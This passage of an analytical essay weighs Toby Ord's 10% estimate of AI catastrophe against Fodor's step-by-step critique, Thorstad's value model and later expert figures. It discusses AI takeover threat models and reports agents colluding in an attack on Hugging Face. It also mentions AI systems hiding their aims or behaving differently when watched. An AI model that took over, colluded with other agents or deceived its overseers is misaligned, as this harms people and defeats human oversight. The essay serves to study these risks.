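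The blogger also tried a mixture of 50 well-studied threats and 50 speculative ones with larger errors. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord estimates that the risk from AI is only a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, so on these assumptions he could consistently conclude that nuclear war is the bigger risk. That result depends on drawing both groups of threats from the same distribution, which assumes that nobody knows any reason why machines more capable than people might be more dangerous than existing weapons.

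Nearly everybody's list has AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war near the top. If the curse explained the rankings, different groups would often disagree about the top threat, since a new run of the simulation usually produces a new winner. The blogger answers that the people making the lists have influenced one another for twenty years and may have inherited an early mistake. That may be true, but it would be ordinary groupthink, which can happen without any ranking.

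The curse applies in full only if Ord never adjusted his 10% for how rare such catastrophes should be. He meant it as a credence that takes everything into account, but he also declined to start from a tiny probability and demand proof before raising it. Anyone who thinks he should have started lower has good reason to cut his figure, and the table shows how much the size of the cut depends on assumptions nobody can check.

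### Fodor's case against the premises

James Fodor replied to Ord's book in 2020 by breaking the AI catastrophe into four steps and giving a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| People develop AI that outperforms them in essentially everything within a century | 0.5 |
| The AI gains the power to take over | 0.1 |
| It has a reason to take over | 0.1 |
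| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 0.1 |

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

Fodor's estimate is 0.0005, or 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's. Hadshar's comparison lists it as 0.0005%, a hundred times too low, probably because somebody added a percent sign to 0.0005. With the correct figure, a catastrophe would favour Ord's estimate over Fodor's by 200 to 1 instead of 20,000 to 1.

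Fodor argued that AI researchers have no special skill at predicting when such AI will arrive. He thought the deep learning of the time had basic limits, since it was good at single tasks, needed huge amounts of data and had no robust understanding of the world. He expected that overcoming these limits would take substantially new ideas, and that scientists would probably simulate a whole human brain first. One commenter disagreed and bet that within five years, systems that learned mainly by imitation would work well on tasks with no clear measure of success. In March 2023, about two and a half years later, the commenter pointed to ChatGPT as proof. This part of Fodor's case has aged worst, but it barely affects his total, because he gave the first step the same 1 in 2 as Ord. Raising that to 95% would only bring his estimate to about 0.1%.

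His low figure depends on the other three steps. On power, he argued that people rule the planet because they cooperate and build on one another's work, as well as because they are clever. Hitler and Stalin weren't the greatest minds of their time, and they took over governments that already existed. An AI without a body would struggle to inspire the loyalty and fear that they did. The commenter answered that an AI could deal with people through a screen, as people were doing during the Covid pandemic, and that future AI might be better than people at whatever lets someone dominate others.

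Cooperation between AI systems now looks like less of an obstacle. METR investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents made in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Breaking into one company is far from taking over a government, but the report weakens the argument that the second step should be put at 1 in 10 because machines can't organise themselves.

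Fodor objected that Ord had assumed an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible, while people often settle for what is good enough or act from habit. Developments in AI supported this objection for a few years, since chatbots that imitate human writing don't obviously have goals, but Ord thinks reinforcement learning has since undone much of that support.

Fodor's last step is his weakest. He argued that an AI in power might change its goals, much as people have developed values that evolution never gave them, so its rule might not last. The commenter put the chance that such an AI would change enough to release humanity at under 1%. An AI with the motive and the means to take over would also have reason to guard its power and goals, and the step includes extinction, which no later change in its goals could undo. A 1 in 10 chance of permanence seems much too low given the earlier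 steps.

Errors of this kind grow when people multiply the estimates that contain them. titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and should have better odds in the later ones. Similarly, an AI that had already outmanoeuvred every government would be more likely than an average AI to stay in control.

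The commenter went through the same four steps and got about 1%, mainly because it seemed unlikely that any single AI would become powerful enough. Allowing for many AI systems acting together raised the commenter's estimate to 8%. If Fodor raised each of his last three steps from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 and the first to 95%, he would get 12%. So raising three judgements about fivefold is enough to close the gap between his estimate and Ord's.

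Fodor also complained that Ord gave no working for the 10% in a book of more than 400 pages, which made the estimate impossible to criticise in detail. That was a fair criticism of the book. The two factors Ord gave in an interview only partly answer it, because he never divided the 1 in 5 into steps that people could argue about separately.

### Why some people think it is too low

In an online discussion titled *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, the questioner compared Ord with MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, whose view seemed far more pessimistic. Several people replied that Yudkowsky was the unusual one, and that Ord was close to the average in a survey of people who work on long-term AI risk. Another pointed out that Ord's figure covers more than extinction.

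One commenter replied that moving from 10% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, while moving from 50% to 99% takes a ratio of 99. By this measure, Ord is much closer to someone who thinks the outcome is a toss-up than that person is to Yudkowsky. The commenter also asked how people would react if astronomers announced a 10% chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2082, a forecast that hardly anyone would call optimistic.

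Other people with inside knowledge of AI development have since given much higher figures. In NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* (2026), Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. He argues that researchers don't know how to give an AI priorities it will reliably follow, that systems may behave differently when watched, and that people are starting to use one AI to check another's work instead of checking it themselves.

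Ord's 2026 forecast implies roughly a 40% chance that AI capable of taking over the world will exist within ten years. If Turner accepted that, he would have to think that such AI would kill everyone about 80% of the time, and soon after it arrived. He may instead expect such AI sooner than Ord does. Turner also said that the outcome "depends on what we do next" and described what would happen if companies carried on as they are. Ord's 10% allows for people changing course. His business-as-usual figure for all risks together was also about one in three, though over a century.

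Ord's 2020 book already described an AI that hides its aims and that nobody knows how to align, so none of Turner's reasons would have surprised him. They support a high second factor but don't show that it should be 80% instead of 20%. The better argument that 10% is too low is that such AI now seems likely to arrive much sooner, which leads to a figure nearer 20% than one in three.

### What a high estimate is good for

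David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) accepts high estimates like Ord's for the sake of argument, and argues that they usually weaken the case that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. People often make that case by pointing to how long the future could be, and they cite high estimates in support. The paper extends a model that Ord developed with Thomas Adamczewski.

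In the simplest version, every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of an extinction that ends everything. The expected value of the future is then:

V = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Whatever the risk is, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because people who survive in a more dangerous world have a shorter expected future. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less the higher the risk is. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century from now on, from 20% to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

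Thorstad finds one good way to defend the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, which is to assume the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through a short dangerous period and then becomes very safe, surviving this century makes an enormous future possible. Ord believes something like this, and the "precipice" of his title is the dangerous period. The table shows how many centuries' worth of value a 10% cut in this century's risk would bring under Thorstad's formula if the risk then fell to 1 in 10,000 per century, Ord's figure for natural risks.

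| Length of dangerous period | Risk of 1 in 6 per century | Risk of 1 in 60 per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 167 | 17 |
| 6 centuries | 67 | 15 |
| 20 centuries | 5.3 | 12 |
| 50 centuries | 0.12 | 7.4 |

Thorstad's argument doesn't show that pessimism always undermines the case for reducing existential risk, because Ord's high total makes that work more valuable if the dangerous period is short. Thorstad is right that the lower estimate gives the stronger case if the period lasts twenty centuries or more. The work therefore has astronomical value only if humanity becomes about a thousand times safer within a few centuries and stays that way, which Thorstad thinks probably won't happen. An AI that stayed under human control might bring such safety, but Ord's 10% gives no information about whether it would. The number can still justify precautions for the sake of people alive now,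 without any claim about the distant future.

Tim Harford objects more to how people use such estimates in conversation than to the value of Ord's figure. He asks whether people who exchange estimates of P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, are starting a serious discussion or avoiding one. Forecasts often serve as small talk, bids for attention or advertising. He tells of planners at a mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They might have got the total right and still failed to foresee that laptops and game consoles would supply much of it, which was what mattered. Harford thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer.

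Readers of Ord's table could make the planners' mistake. When two people both say 10%, one may mean a sudden seizure of power by AI and the other a slow decline in human influence, and those call for different precautions. But Ord published his number with a chapter describing what he feared, so the objection applies mainly to people who repeat the number without that description.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and millions of people discovered that AI specialists routinely exchange odds of 10%, 20% or more. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that journalists hear "10%" from an alignment scientist and take it for an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting such events. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers,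 With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) adds that most of the AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from.

The criticism is fair, but the numbers prompted questions that years of words like "serious" had not. It is less clear whether people learn much from the answers. One of Hanania's readers thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. Another warns that a low forecast doesn't show that governments needn't regulate AI, because the forecaster may be assuming that they will.

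The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he had avoided the subject, partly because he feared the moral duties that would follow. He wondered how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, which he says isn't an extreme view in some circles, and didn't try to reduce it. He decided that he had to think harder about the risk after joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety.

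Gowers describes the debate as layers: the arguments that occur to everyone first, the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill people, an argument he now places in the first layer. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. His account also supports Harford's complaint, because a bare estimate of, say, 1% doesn't show whether the person giving it knows all of the replies or none.

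### Whether later figures near 10% support it

Several well-known researchers have since named figures close to Ord's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", though Harford also quotes him as saying that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The writer Andrew Doyle reports that Hinton had earlier put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. The median in the December 2024 survey was also 10%.

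These people were answering different questions, so their figures agree less than they seem to. A steady risk of 10% per decade is 65% per century, and 10% to 20% in thirty years is 30% to 52% per century. These conversions are rough, because AI risk is unlikely to be steady. Both men were also forecasting extinction alone, while Ord's 10% covers a century and includes catastrophes that people survive. If all three were carefully estimating the same danger, Hubinger's number should be well below Ord's. Instead, his figure is evidence for a much higher estimate than Ord's.

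People may also say "10%" because it is a round number that sounds serious without sounding certain. The wording of a question can also change such answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds instead of percentages, the estimates were roughly a million times lower. The request for odds came with examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. titotal thinks both forms of the question may have pulled people toward a familiar range, because everyday percentages run from 1 to 100 and "1 in" suggests lotteries.

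Earlier estimates also influence later ones. titotal imagines a famous thinker who guesses 5% for some new danger. Colleagues start from that figure, outsiders defer to the colleagues, and soon 5% is the moderate view. A first guess of 0.1% might have become the moderate view just as easily. Ord's 1 in 10, a single figure in a popular book, could easily have had this effect, though earlier estimates may have influenced it too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar effect among forecasters whom organisers pay to predict one another's answers. The published XPT medians are an obvious starting point for these forecasters, so their estimates may converge without new evidence.

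Who gives the estimates could also bias them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI will change the world, and that in the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Other biases lower estimates, since people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and some avoid alarming information.

An anchored figure is weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a well-informed researcher would say "about 10%" four times in ten if the evidence supported 10%, and three times in ten if it supported 1%, because everybody has heard the 10% figure. Each answer of "about 10%" has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in favour of Ord's estimate over a sceptic's 1%. Ten independent answers would have a combined ratio of about 18, which is strong evidence. If nine of the ten researchers had followed the first, the combined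 ratio would be no more than 1.33.

Turner's estimate of one in three and the low medians among superforecasters show that not everyone anchors on one in ten. The reasons people give are better evidence than their figures. Hinton left Google in 2023, partly to warn about technology he had helped create, and his change of mind deserves some weight even though his 10% adds almost no evidence to Ord's.
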